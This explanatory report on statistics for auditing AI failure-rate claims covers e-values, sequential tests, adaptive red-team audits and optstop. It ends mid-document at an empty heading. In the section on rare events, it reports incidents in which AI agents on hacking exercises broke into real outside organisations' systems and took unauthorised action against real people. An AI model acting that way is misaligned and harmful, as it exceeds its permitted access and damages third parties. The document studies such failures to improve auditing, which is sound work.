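- The ratio between the two parties' prior probabilities must rise or fall steadily from the lowest failure rate to the highest. The auditors with the uniform and Beta(5,45) priors don't meet this condition, because the second gives relatively more weight to rates near 8% than to rates well above or below.
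- It must be possible to rank the results so that a better result always favours lower failure rates over higher ones. Counts of failures in independent tests meet this condition.

Alonso and Câmara give an example in which the ranking condition fails. A politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit may be 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician expects 1.1 and the bureaucrat expects 1.7, and each knows what the other thinks. The politician therefore believes that a full trial would probably disappoint the bureaucrat, and does better with a trial that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat's expectation rises to 1.83, an outcome the politician considers 90% likely and the bureaucrat 60% likely. On average, the politician expects the bureaucrat to end at 1.8, even further from the politician's own view. A developer that doubts its model but faces a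 trusting auditor could look for a similar test, one that reveals only whether the failure rate is middling or at either extreme.

Kartik and colleagues also applied their theorem to voluntary tests, where someone with private knowledge of a product's quality decides whether to pay for a test. They found that a more informative test attracts fewer volunteers. People assume that anyone who takes the test has a fairly good product, so the weakest volunteer benefits from being grouped with better ones. An accurate test removes that benefit. If audits are voluntary, more rigorous ones may therefore deter developers with borderline models.

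### The theorem in the laboratory

Agranov and Detkova (2026), in *How People Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested whether people expect what the theorem predicts. They recruited about 600 Americans online and asked how likely various statements were to be true, such as that rhino horn is made of the same protein as hair and nails. One group then received a hint about each statement and revised their answers. The hints were right either 65% or 90% of the time. Participants in another group gave their own prior for a statement, then learned the prior of some people in the first group and how accurate those people's hints were. They had to predict those people's average posterior without seeing the hints. Accurate predictions improved their chance of a $10 bonus.

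When the two sides' priors were within five percentage points of each other, participants expected almost no change on average, as they should according to the theory. When the priors differed, they expected the others to move towards them by about 12 points with the 65% hints and 17 with the 90% hints.

By Bayes's rule, the accuracy of the hints should have mattered much more when the priors were far apart. Someone with a 90% prior should expect a person with a 10% prior to move about 3 points on average after a hint that is 65% accurate, and 31 points after one that is 90% accurate. Participants expected a clearly larger effect from the more accurate hints only when the priors were more than 40 points apart. For politically charged statements, the accuracy of the hints made no difference.

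Agranov and Detkova traced this mainly to how participants thought others would react to a particular hint. Another group, who did see the hint, predicted much the same reaction however accurate it was, and expected others to revise their opinions less than they actually did. The participants were members of the public answering quiz questions, whereas a developer's statisticians could do the calculation. But if the managers who pay for the tests share this intuition, they will underestimate how much a more informative test could help persuade a sceptical auditor.

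## Which conclusions hold under any stopping rule?

An auditor can sometimes conclude that a failure rate is below a stated level without knowing when or why the tests ended. To do this, the auditor treats the tests as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at or above that level. If the developer chooses the bets before seeing the results, large winnings are unlikely when the hypothesis is true, regardless of when testing stops or what prior anyone holds. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the failure rate is below the stated level.

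### Betting against a failure rate

A sceptic who doubts that a model's failure rate is as high as 5% starts with $1 and bets 80% of their money before each test that the model will pass. If the failure rate is 5%, fair odds pay $1 for every $19 staked on a pass. A pass therefore turns $1 into $1.042, and a failure leaves 20 cents. Each test multiplies the likelihood ratio of a 1% failure rate against a 5% rate by the same factors, so the sceptic's wealth in dollars always equals that ratio. After 72 straight passes, it is about $19.50.

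*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) measures evidence against a hypothesis by the wealth of a sceptic who bets against it at odds that would be fair if it were true. Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, so if the sceptic gets rich, either they were lucky or the hypothesis is false. The paper traces the mathematics to Jean Ville's work in 1939. By Ville's inequality, if the hypothesis is true, the chance that the sceptic's $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20.

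To see why, suppose that the sceptic stops betting on reaching $20. Stopping can't make a fair game profitable, so after any given number of tests the sceptic's average wealth is still $1. Wealth is never negative, because the sceptic never stakes more than they have. If P is the chance of having reached $20 by then, those cases alone contribute at least 20 × P to the average, so

20 × P ≤ 1, and therefore P ≤ 1/20.

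This holds however many tests are run, so it also holds for the chance of ever reaching $20. A developer may stop because of a release date, an empty budget or a good result, but it can only report a level of wealth that the sceptic actually reached.

An e-process is any running measure of evidence against a hypothesis that is never negative and, if the hypothesis is true, has an expected value of at most 1 when testing stops, whatever the stopping rule. If the hypothesis covers several failure rates, this must hold for each of them. Statisticians call the final value of an e-process an e-value. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 19 is therefore at most 1/19, and the probability that it reaches any level c above 1 is at most 1/c.

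### What a ratio of 19 supports

If the true failure rate is f, each test multiplies the sceptic's wealth on average by

1.042 × (1−f) + 0.2 × f = 1.042 − 0.842 × f.

On average, each test multiplies the sceptic's money by 1 when the failure rate f is 5%, and by less than 1 when f is higher. If the model fails 10% of tests, for example, the sceptic loses about 4% per test on average. The likelihood ratio of 1% against 5% is therefore an e-process for the whole hypothesis "5% or more", and a model in that range has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever reaching a ratio of 19. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) shows that no other valid bet against this hypothesis grows faster if the true rate is 1%.

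So a ratio of 19 supports the claim that the failure rate is below 5%, but not that it is 1%, because the same bet also makes money at many other low rates. Any model that fails less than about 2.5% of tests is certain to reach 19 eventually. That was a serious problem when the developer took the ratio as evidence for a rate of 1%, but it isn't a problem for the claim "below 5%", which is true of all these models. A model that fails 3% of tests has about an even chance of reaching 19. If it does, the auditor correctly concludes that its failure rate is below 5%, and if it doesn't, the auditor draws no conclusion.

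A developer that wants to claim "below 2%" has to test against a failure rate of 2%. It could use the likelihood ratio of 1% to 2%, which rises by about 1% with each pass and halves with each failure. If a model fails 2.2% of tests, this ratio has less than a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, whereas the ratio of 1% to 5% was certain to reach it eventually. If a model fails 1% of tests, the developer needs about 960 tests on average to support the claim, compared with about 120 for "below 5%".

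The bets remain fair or worse for the sceptic even if the failure rate changes, as long as every test has at least a 5% chance of failure given everything that came before. If the developer adjusts its safeguards during testing, a ratio of 20 is still evidence that the chance of failure was below 5% on some of the tests. But the version it releases may not be the one that did well.

### Wald's two boundaries

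A sceptic who stops betting only after reaching a target wealth may never stop. Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds a lower boundary. The tester updates the likelihood ratio after each test, approves the model if the ratio reaches the upper boundary, rejects it if the ratio falls to the lower one, and otherwise continues. Wald's approximate formula gives boundaries of 19 and 1/19 for error rates of 5%. Boundaries of 20 and 1/20 guarantee that neither rate exceeds 5%.

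The table compares three ways to test 1% against 5%. The fixed plan is the shortest that keeps both error rates at or below 5%.

| Plan | Average tests if the rate is 1% | Average tests if the rate is 5% | Approved at 1% | Approved at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 181 tests, approve with at most 4 failures | 181 | 181 | 96% | 5% |
| Stop at 20 or 1/20 | about 115 | about 80 | 97% | 5% |
| Stop only at 20 | about 120 | usually endless | 100% | 5% |

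A ratio that falls to the lower boundary of 1/20 is evidence that the failure rate is above 1%, because the inverse ratio, of 5% against 1%, is an e-process for "1% or less". A model that fails 2.5% of tests will eventually reach one of the boundaries, typically after about 170 tests, and either conclusion will be true.

Ramdas and Wang give a similar comparison for a coin that lands heads either 50% or 60% of the time. A fixed plan with error rates of 5% needs 280 tosses, while Wald's test needs about 139 on average. The fixed plan rejects the fair coin at 154 heads in 280 tosses, although the likelihood ratio is then about 0.96, which slightly favours the fair coin.

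If the money runs out before Wald's test reaches either boundary, the test gives no verdict, but a second tester can still build on the e-process's value. Suppose a developer stops after 50 passes with a ratio of 7.9. Ramdas and Wang prove that the second tester can continue from that ratio, even with a new bet based on the first results. An auditor who keeps the same bet would need 23 more passes to reach 20. The auditor has to trust the developer's first 50 results but doesn't need to know why the developer stopped.

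### Intervals that are valid at every moment

An auditor may want to know which failure rates remain plausible instead of testing one claim. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every test, with at least a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate only at a sample size chosen in advance.

An auditor can build a confidence sequence by imagining a separate sceptic for each possible failure rate, who starts with $1 and bets against that rate. After each test, the confidence set contains the rates whose sceptics have never reached $20. The sceptic betting against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the true rate has at least a 95% chance of always staying in the set.

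Ramdas and colleagues describe one way to choose the bets, which is to start with any prior, update it with the results, and set each sceptic's wealth equal to the prior density at their rate divided by the posterior density at that rate. Nobody has to believe the prior, because it only determines how the sceptics spread their money. With a uniform prior, the posterior density at rate r after n straight passes is (n+1) × (1−r)^n, so the interval contains every rate where this density is above 1/20.

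After 300 passes, the interval runs from 0% to 2.9%, and its upper limit is nearly three times the 1% given by the rule of three. If the sceptics bet half their starting money on the model never failing, the upper limit falls to 1.2%, but they would lose that half at the first failure. A poor prior here makes the interval wider than necessary but not invalid, so a developer and an auditor with different beliefs can both accept it.

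### When a Bayes factor is an e-process

If the hypothesis being tested is a single failure rate, such as exactly 5%, every Bayes factor against it is an e-process, provided the developer fixes the prior over the other rates in advance. The sceptic can divide the first dollar among bets on those rates in proportion to the prior.

A Bayes factor may not be an e-process when a hypothesis covers a range of failure rates, because it averages over the range. Suppose an auditor compares "below 2%" with "2% to 10%" and spreads the prior evenly within each. Before the first test, the average failure rate is 1% under the first hypothesis and 6% under the second. A pass therefore multiplies the Bayes factor by 0.99/0.94, or 1.053, and a failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.06, or 0.167. If the model's true failure rate is 6%, the first test leaves the Bayes factor unchanged on average. If the true rate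 is 2%, which is still within the second hypothesis, the first test raises it by 3.5% on average. The Bayes factor is therefore not an e-process for "2% to 10%", although its expected value is 1 when averaged over the prior.

Ramdas and Wang see this as a general weakness of Bayesian tests, which can satisfy the person who holds the prior without convincing anyone else. For a failure rate, the auditor can easily fix this by keeping the even spread below 2% but comparing it with exactly 2%, the unsafe rate that makes good results most likely. For hypotheses with no obvious worst case, a method called universal inference divides by the highest probability of the results under any member of the hypothesis. This always produces an e-process, though often a slower one than necessary.

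A few Bayes factors for ranges control the error rate without adjustment. De Heide proved that the special priors for the spread of measurements, which keep the odds calibrated, also control the error rate under the same stopping rules.

### What the guarantee costs

Wald's test needs fewer tests on average than a fixed plan, but an open-ended test can approve fewer models by a deadline. By the 181st test, the fixed plan in the table approves 96% of models that fail 1% of tests. A sceptic who stops only at $20 has approved 84% of them by then, and would need up to 273 tests to approve at least 95%. The anytime-valid p-value, which is one divided by the highest wealth so far, is also a stricter measure of a finished record. Alder's 72 passes have a p-value of 2.5% under its fixed plan, but an anytime-valid p-value of 5.1%, the same as Birch's.

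The choice of bet also affects how many tests it takes to turn $1 into $20. The table shows the number of tests needed when betting against 5%.

| Bet | If the model fails 1% | If the model fails 3% |
|---|---|---|
| On a rate of 1% | about 120 | about half never get there |
| On a rate of 3% | about 195 | about 615 |
| Half the money on each | at most about 150 | at most about 760 |

Dividing the money gives up a little of the winnings at either rate but protects against a bad guess. The riskiest choice, which Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm", is to stake everything on a pass each time. The sceptic then reaches $20 after 59 straight passes, the same number that a fixed plan allowing no failures would need. But a single failure leaves them with nothing to bet on later tests.

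They also warn of "e-hacking", in which someone tries many bets on the same results and reports only the best. Suppose a model fails 30 of 1,000 tests. A sceptic who bet on a 3% failure rate from the start has $132, while one who bet on 1% has a small fraction of a cent. A developer that bet on 1% can't switch to 3% after seeing the results. An auditor using e-values doesn't need to know why the developer stopped testing, but does need to know when it chose its bet, and a dated plan would show that.

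An e-process also doesn't protect against hidden runs. If a developer plans 20 separate sequences of tests and starts each with $1, it has staked $20 in total, so a single result of $20 may be no profit. An auditor can correct for this by dividing the best result by 20, but only if they know how many sequences the developer planned.

The bets must also be fair, and they may not be if the tests are related. When the developer rewrote 30 prompts into 300, all ten variants of each prompt always passed or failed together. Once the first variant passes, the other nine are certain to pass, so the sceptic wins those bets without risk. An unsafe model has a 21% chance of passing all 30 originals, which would leave the sceptic with more than $200,000. The developer should place one bet per original prompt. Even fair bets can't detect a model that behaves differently in real use.

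### Three readings of 19.5

Suppose a frequentist, a Bayesian and a likelihood theorist all receive Birch's record of 72 passes, with its e-value of 19.5. The frequentist judges evidence by how often a method goes wrong. A model that fails at least 5% of tests would reach an e-value this high at most 5.1% of the time. This bound is slightly above the usual 5% level, and one more pass would bring it below.

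The Bayesian can multiply their prior odds by 19.5 only if they are comparing a failure rate of 1% with one of 5%. If they spread their prior evenly from 0% to 5% under "safe" and from 5% to 10% under "unsafe", the same 72 passes give a Bayes factor of 42, which turns even odds into a probability of about 98% for "safe". The likelihood theorist compares specific rates without using a prior. The passes favour 1% over 5% by 19.5 to 1 but 4% over 5% by only 2.1 to 1, so the likelihood theorist has no single figure for how strongly they support a rate below 5%.

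All three can ignore a non-informative stopping rule, but they differ if management stopped the official tests because an internal team had found a failure. The frequentist's error guarantee still holds, because an unsafe model is no more likely than before to reach 19 at some point, but a Bayesian who knows why the tests stopped should cut the likelihood ratio from 19.5 to 8.3. An error guarantee describes how often a procedure misleads, so an auditor can accept it while knowing something that makes this particular result less convincing.

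They can also disagree when later tests weaken a result. Suppose the model passes 73 tests, which raises the ratio to 20.3, and then fails two, which lowers it to 0.81. A frequentist who rejected "5% or more" at the 73rd test can keep that verdict and its error rate, but the Bayesian and the likelihood theorist now see slight evidence for 5% over 1%. Ramdas and Wang compare relying on the highest ratio to judging a company by the most money it has ever had. An auditor deciding whether to approve the model should use the latest ratio.

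### Sequential tests of language models

Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests whether models understand price charts, notes that evaluators routinely stop early because of budgets, interim results or a provider withdrawing a model. Its e-process remains valid under every stopping rule. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses e-processes to rank several models.

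The clearest measured reduction in marking comes from *CELEUS* (2026), which estimates a model's score on a large pool of questions without marking every answer. A predictor that needs little compute estimates the marks, and the method tends to select the answers whose predicted marks are least certain. It then corrects for this uneven selection and updates a confidence sequence after each marked answer. In experiments, it reached the desired precision with 54–62% fewer marked answers than the methods it was compared with. Using small language models to predict the marks of much larger ones improved efficiency by 10–23% over a version without predictions.

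These savings are mainly in marking, because the method uses the model's answers to the whole pool. They are valuable if experts have to judge each answer, but less so if running the model is the main expense. The method is also poorly suited to claims about rare failures. To generalise from the pool to all similar questions, it widens the interval by an amount that depends on the pool's size. With 1,000 questions and half of a 5% error rate set aside for this step, the interval widens by 4.7 percentage points on each side. The developer couldn't establish a failure rate "below 2%" even if it marked all 1,000 answers and found no failures, although the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3%.

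Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use earlier models' results on the same questions to predict which questions will be most informative about a new model. They found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than their more elaborate rules. The method is slower when its predictions are poor or when it chooses some questions very rarely. The result of a rarely chosen question must be weighted heavily, so the sceptic has to bet cautiously on every question in case it is one of those.

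## What can auditors conclude when they choose tests as they go?

An auditor who chooses each test based on earlier results can show that a model has a weakness, but can't tell from those tests how often the model fails overall. If the auditor finds no weakness, that is reassuring only to the extent that the search was good.

Suppose a model fails 1% of all requests, and every failure comes from requests framed as fiction, which make up 5% of the total. The model then fails 20% of fiction requests. An auditor who tests requests at random will see about one failure in 100 tests. An auditor who notices an early failure on a story, and runs half of all later tests on fiction, will see about one failure in ten of those later tests. That rate differs from the failure rate for fiction (20%), for other requests (0%) and for real use (1%).

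Automated searches have the same limitation. *CART* (2026) presents a system that attacks a model to find its failures (red teaming) and uses each result to help choose the next test. It found more failures than a fixed list of tests on every model where the two could be compared, but the results "do not estimate failure rates in real deployment".

### Two hypotheses

Zhou and colleagues worked out what an auditor can conclude when it chooses tests as it goes. They look for failure modes, which are sets of inputs that make up at least a stated share of real use and on which the model's average score is below a stated threshold. In their experiments, the minimum share was 5%.

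They test two null hypotheses side by side. The model's null is that no weak group exists. The auditor's null is that, from some point within a budget of m tests, the auditor's search strategy picks only weak groups.

The auditor tests the null hypothesis that the model has no weak group by placing bets. Before each test, the auditor uses the results so far to choose a group, bets that the model will do badly on it, and draws a case from it at random. If the null is true, every bet is fair at best. The auditor's wealth is then an e-process, and the chance that $1 ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, however the auditor chooses the groups.

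In the fiction example, suppose the threshold is a failure rate of 5% and the auditor bets on a rate of 20%. Each failure multiplies the auditor's money by 4, and each pass shrinks it by about 16%. An auditor who already suspects fiction reaches $20 after about 25 tests on average. An auditor who runs 25 random tests has only a 22% chance of seeing even one failure.

An auditor who has to search first loses money while searching. After 50 passes on other kinds of request, the dollar has shrunk to about a fiftieth of a cent, and the auditor would then need about 87 tests of fiction to reach $20. Zhou and colleagues reduce this loss by dividing the dollar in advance among bets that start at different times. One cent held back until the auditor turned to fiction would reach $20 after about 58 tests. Zhou and colleagues also let the auditor revise the failure rate used in the bets as results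 come in.

The calculation assumes that the auditor can draw cases at random from a group as it occurs in real use, but red teamers often write their own cases. A weak group they find this way may be rarer in real use than the stated minimum. If they find none, they can draw conclusions only about the kinds of case they tend to write.

### What it means to pass

The auditor can reject the auditor's null if the model performs well enough on the groups that the strategy picks after the budget runs out. The model then passes this audit, but another auditor might still find a group on which it performs poorly.

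In the fiction example, an auditor who tests requests at random is certain to pass the model eventually, because the model fails only 1% of these tests, well below the 5% threshold. The auditor can conclude that the strategy didn't settle on a weak group, but would be wrong to conclude that no weak group exists.

A pass supports the broader conclusion only if the strategy is "asymptotically consistent", a term from Zhou and colleagues. Whenever a weak group exists, such a strategy eventually picks only groups that perform below the threshold. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with this kind of strategy, as the budget grows without limit, the auditor's null is false exactly when the model has no weak group. One strategy that can qualify is to test cases at random while training a second model to predict where the audited model will fail.

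This condition is demanding, but it concerns the long run and doesn't set how many tests are enough, so a consistent auditor can still miss a weak group in the first 250 tests. Taken literally, it also excludes an auditor who keeps using one test in twenty to explore, because some of those tests will always fall on sound groups. The automated auditor in Zhou and colleagues' own science-question experiment explored at about this rate.

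### Why an audit can't end early with a pass

A developer testing a fixed claim such as "below 5%" can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but an auditor testing the auditor's null can't. Zhou and colleagues prove that before the budget is spent, any procedure that wrongly passes a model at most 5% of the time will also rightly pass one at most 5% of the time, which is no better than passing one model in twenty at random.

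The proof compares two searches with a budget of 40 tests. Both pick the same groups for the first 39 tests, but from the 40th onwards one picks only weak groups while the other keeps picking sound ones. Nobody can tell the searches apart before the 40th test, so any procedure has the same chance of announcing a pass before then in both. That chance can't exceed 5% in the search that goes on to pick weak groups, so it can't exceed 5% in the other either.

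The auditor therefore waits until the 40th test to start betting on a pass, with a fresh dollar. If the threshold is a failure rate of 5% and the auditor bets on 1%, reaching $20 takes 73 straight passes, so the auditor can report a pass at the 112th test at the earliest. The auditor can report a weak group at any time, even during the first 40 tests.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a larger budget when the stakes are high or the auditor is looking for rarer weaknesses. To protect typical users, the auditor could set the budget at the number of cases one might try. In their science-question experiment, budgets of 10, 40 and 70 gave similar results.

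### Science questions and clinical notes

The first experiment used 448 difficult science questions. The researchers simulated right and wrong answers so that they knew where the weakness was. The threshold was 85% accuracy. Biology and physics always met it, while accuracy in chemistry ranged from 25–40% in the worst setting to 60–77% in the mildest. Each audit could use up to 250 questions, and the researchers repeated each setting 100 times.

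An auditor who knew the weak group in advance could expose it in about 15 to 25 questions. An automated auditor without this information trained small neural networks on the wording of the questions and the results so far, then tested where it predicted the lowest accuracy. It did best when it could both revise its bets and spread them over different starting times.

Auditors who followed fixed plans did much worse, and often passed flawed models. One spread its questions evenly over the known subjects and levels. Another used 30 extra questions to decide where to test, then didn't update its plan. Both tested the weak group too little for its failures to outweigh good results elsewhere. As Zhou and colleagues point out, these passes were mathematically correct, but a reader could easily mistake them for evidence that the model had no weakness.

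When the model had no weak group, the better auditors took longer to pass it because they kept looking for the groups where it did worst, and results close to the threshold are weak evidence for a pass. So a quick pass may just mean that the auditor didn't look very hard. No method reported a weak group that didn't exist, but this was an easy check because even chemistry was at 92–96% accuracy in that setting.

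The second experiment used a real system that reads hospital notes and extracts facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have housing. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. With the threshold at 83%, the system as a whole looked acceptable, but 11 categories fell short. The automated auditor wasn't told which ones, but it learned to test them more often.

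The worst category, at 58%, was identifying high-priority patients, such as those dying or at risk of abuse. It accounts for 1 in 28 comparisons (3.6%), which is below the 5% minimum for a weak group. The system failed the audit because several poor categories together made up a large enough group to meet that minimum. If identifying high-priority patients had been the only poor category, the system would still have satisfied the model's null hypothesis. An auditor who cares about a rare but serious failure has to set the minimum share low enough to include it, and will then need a larger search.

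### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Auditors who do want an average can also stop early, as long as they don't choose the moment because the average looks good. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has released a free tool for this called optstop. According to AISI's *Optimal stopping*, the tool stops a set of tests when the estimate is precise enough or when more data no longer makes it noticeably more precise. Otherwise, it runs all the planned tests.

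Precision here means the width of a credible interval, a range that contains the true rate with a stated probability given the prior and the results. In *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), that probability is 97% by default, and testing in the main experiments stopped once the interval was less than five percentage points wide. The tool applies its rules both to repeated attempts at one question and to the whole set of questions.

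Birch, by contrast, stops when the results favour safety. If the model passes every test, the two rules can stop at almost the same point. With a uniform prior, a 97% interval for the failure rate becomes narrower than five percentage points at the 68th straight pass, which is where the precision rule stops, and Birch stops at the 72nd. But if the model fails 5% of tests, an auditor using the precision rule typically stops after about 360 tests and reports a failure rate of about 5%, while Birch would keep testing and probably never report anything.

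The precision rule isn't completely neutral, because for pass/fail tests the interval narrows fastest when nearly all the results are the same. A model that fails 5% of tests has a 3% chance of passing the first 68, in which case the auditor would stop without having seen a failure. This is a much smaller problem than Birch's, since a chance run of failures can also end the tests early.

Optstop also requires the questions to be in random order, so an auditor can't use it to estimate an average from adaptively chosen tests. Finding weak groups and estimating an average therefore require separate runs.

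### How accurate are the early stops?

Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, which combined three kinds of scoring with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions, with ten attempts per question. Pilditch ran all of the roughly 2,000 trials in each setting and compared the final score with the score at the point where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and the two scores differed by 0.6 percentage points on average.

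To check for bias, Pilditch compared the two scores question by question. In six of the nine settings, the difference was clearly too small to matter, which for most kinds of scoring meant less than two percentage points. The results for the other three were too uncertain to tell. The average difference pooled across all nine was 0.03 points, with an interval from −0.2 to +0.3, which is good evidence that early stopping didn't push scores up or down overall. But a two-point margin is as large as the whole range in a claim such as "below 2%".

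The intervals themselves were less reliable. In a simulation with known true rates, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time, and they never contained it when it was exactly 0% or 100%. The simulation used fixed numbers of questions, so early stopping didn't cause these errors.

In another check, Pilditch shuffled the questions and found that the early intervals contained the full run's estimate in all 90 comparisons for pass/fail and continuous scores. This shows that the order mattered little, but either estimate could still be far from the truth. A frequentist auditor who needs a guaranteed error rate should use a confidence sequence instead.

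The tool applies a stricter stopping rule when a model rarely succeeds, because a single success at a dangerous task may be what the auditor is looking for. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine main settings triggered this rule, so Pilditch tested it separately on simulated data with a success rate of about 1%. Testing stopped after 120 trials with an estimate of 2.7% without the rule, and after 910 trials with an estimate of 0.8% with it. The actual share of successes in the data was 0.65%.

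That test switched on the extra caution for estimates below 10%, while the default threshold is 1%. An estimate of 2.7% is above the default, so with default settings the tool might still have stopped after 120 trials. An auditor who expects a rate near 1% should raise the threshold.

The rule also protects only against missing rare successes. If an auditor scores safe answers as 1 and dangerous ones as 0, a model that fails 1% of tests has a success rate of 99%, and optstop applies no extra caution. The auditor can fix this by scoring dangerous answers as 1 instead. Even then, the tool's statistical model keeps the rate for each question at or above about 0.25%, so it can't support a claim that a model fails only one test in 1,000.

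### When one event is the finding

A run that stops early can give almost the same average as a full run but miss the event that matters most. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 trials, a full run of 2,000 trials has an 86% chance of including at least one case. That chance falls to 60% if the run stops after 910 trials and 11% if it stops after 120. The average from each of these runs could still be accurate to within a percentage point.

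Some recent incidents were much rarer than this. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude models might have reached the internet. In six of these runs, which made up three incidents, a model broke into an outside organisation's real systems. The models had been given a hacking exercise and told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left them connected. A later search found a fourth incident, in one further run.

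Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 2,000 runs chosen at random would have about an 8% chance of including one, so even the full run would probably miss it. Yet when Anthropic built a test that recreated the conditions of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The behaviour was common in a narrow set of conditions that hardly ever came up. (The recreated test was itself a simulation, so these rates may not carry over to the real internet.)

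If a model fails 80% of the time under certain conditions, two attempts under those conditions have a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. But Anthropic learned which conditions to test only from the incidents. Its testing before release had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. An audit built from the earlier tests could have passed the model without including such an exercise.

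A precise score may not measure the event an auditor is asking about. In July 2026, after its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. A tool that stops testing once it has precisely estimated how often agents solve the challenge could stop before any agent takes such action. If every run had the same 8% chance of such action, ten runs would include none 43% of the time.

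An auditor who saves trials with optstop can use them to look for events like these. The tool directs effort to where the score is still uncertain, so the auditor has to decide which unusual conditions to try and read what the model did as well as how it scored. One confirmed break-in shows that a model is capable of breaking in, even if its average score is good.

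## What records and powers does an auditor of frontier AI need?

An auditor needs a complete list of the developer's test runs, an explanation of why the tests ended, and the power to run more tests before giving a verdict. Existing proposals and laws cover how deeply an outsider may examine a model in much more detail than which tests the developer ran and why it stopped testing.

### What to ask for

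Suppose Birch hands over its record of 72 passes. The table lists what the auditor should ask for next.

| Record | What the auditor can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Every run on every version Birch might have released, with passes and failures | Calculate a likelihood ratio. One clean batch gives 19.5 if it was the only batch and 2.5 if there were 20. |
| Why the tests ended, and who decided | Calculate a p-value, or tell whether the decision reflected an unreported result |
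| How Birch chose the tests | Estimate the failure rate in real use |
| Changes to the model, its safeguards or the scoring | Treat the results as evidence about the released system |
| The evidence behind Birch's prior | Judge whether to start closer to Birch's view |

If the auditor can get only one of these, it should be the list of runs. An auditor who has every result can use likelihood ratios or an e-process without knowing Birch's plan, but knowing the plan helps little if 19 other batches are missing.

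### What the proposals ask for

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit can provide. At level 1, the auditor tests one system for a few weeks and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At level 2, which takes months, the auditor also sees samples of the test logs, repeats some internal evaluations and interviews staff. At level 3, the audit lasts for years and the auditor has full access to every model. At level 4, the auditor assumes the company may be trying to deceive them, and also uses tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

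Level 2 is meant to catch "cherry-picking of favorable evaluation results", but whether it does depends on who compiles the logs. If Birch ran 20 batches, reported one and logged them all, a batch drawn at random from the log has a 95% chance of being unreported. If Birch left the other 19 out of the log, no amount of sampling will reveal them. Level 3 adds a check on how the company used its computers, which is meant to reveal large undisclosed training runs. Seventy-two short prompts use far too little computing power to show up in such a check. Only level 4 is meant to detect small hidden jobs, so leaving batches out of the log is one of the easiest ways to mislead an auditor but also among the hardest to rule out.

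None of the four levels lists the reason for stopping among the things an auditor should see, although the decision records available from level 2 might reveal it.

Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes outside assessments that confirm the developer's own work, those that test its claims by different methods, and those that supply expertise the developer lacks. An assessor who repeats tests to confirm their results will usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. Repeating tests with results close to a threshold is a good way to look for optional stopping, because a developer that stops testing on reaching the threshold will report a result only just past it.

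But repeating the same prompts may not show whether the first result was luck. If Birch's model fails on 5% of all possible prompts but the 72 tested happened to be ones it can handle, it will probably handle them again. The Forum also wants reviewers to notice when a developer uses supportive data and dismisses contrary findings. But it doesn't ask developers to disclose every run or explain why testing ended, so a reviewer may never see the contrary findings.

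*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for describing the circumstances of an audit. Under "integrity", the auditor reports how the developer chose them, who paid, what the contract forbids them to disclose, and whether there was any "opinion shopping", in which a company looks for an auditor who will approve. Like hidden batches, opinion shopping raises the chance of a wrong approval. If each of five auditors independently has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a model, a developer that secretly hires all five has a 23% chance of getting at least one approval. Some auditors already disclose part of this information. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies have given it free use of their models.

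The audit card also covers whether anyone will repeat the evaluation and what changes would make it out of date. Staufer and colleagues built the card from 24 aspects of an audit, which include neither unreported runs nor the reason for stopping.

They also scored 20 reports on advanced AI systems, published between 2023 and 2025, from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly each covered the items on the form. The average score was 0.15 for integrity and 0.35 for access and resources. Only three reports gave any details of how the organisation chose its evaluators, or of the evaluators' conflicts of interest or contracts, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide human scores for comparison. No report described what would make its results obsolete.

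*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into access to the model, information about it, and time. The time ranges from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper argues that lasting access to the same version of a model would let outsiders reproduce results and make it harder for developers to pick out their best runs.

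An outside evaluator's deadline is also a stopping rule, but it is harmless if both sides agree on it in advance. If the developer can watch the results come in and withdraw access early, the auditor's own record has the same problem as Birch's. The auditor should publish the agreed dates and say whether the developer kept to them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gave its assessment window as 16 February to 16 March.

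### What the law requires

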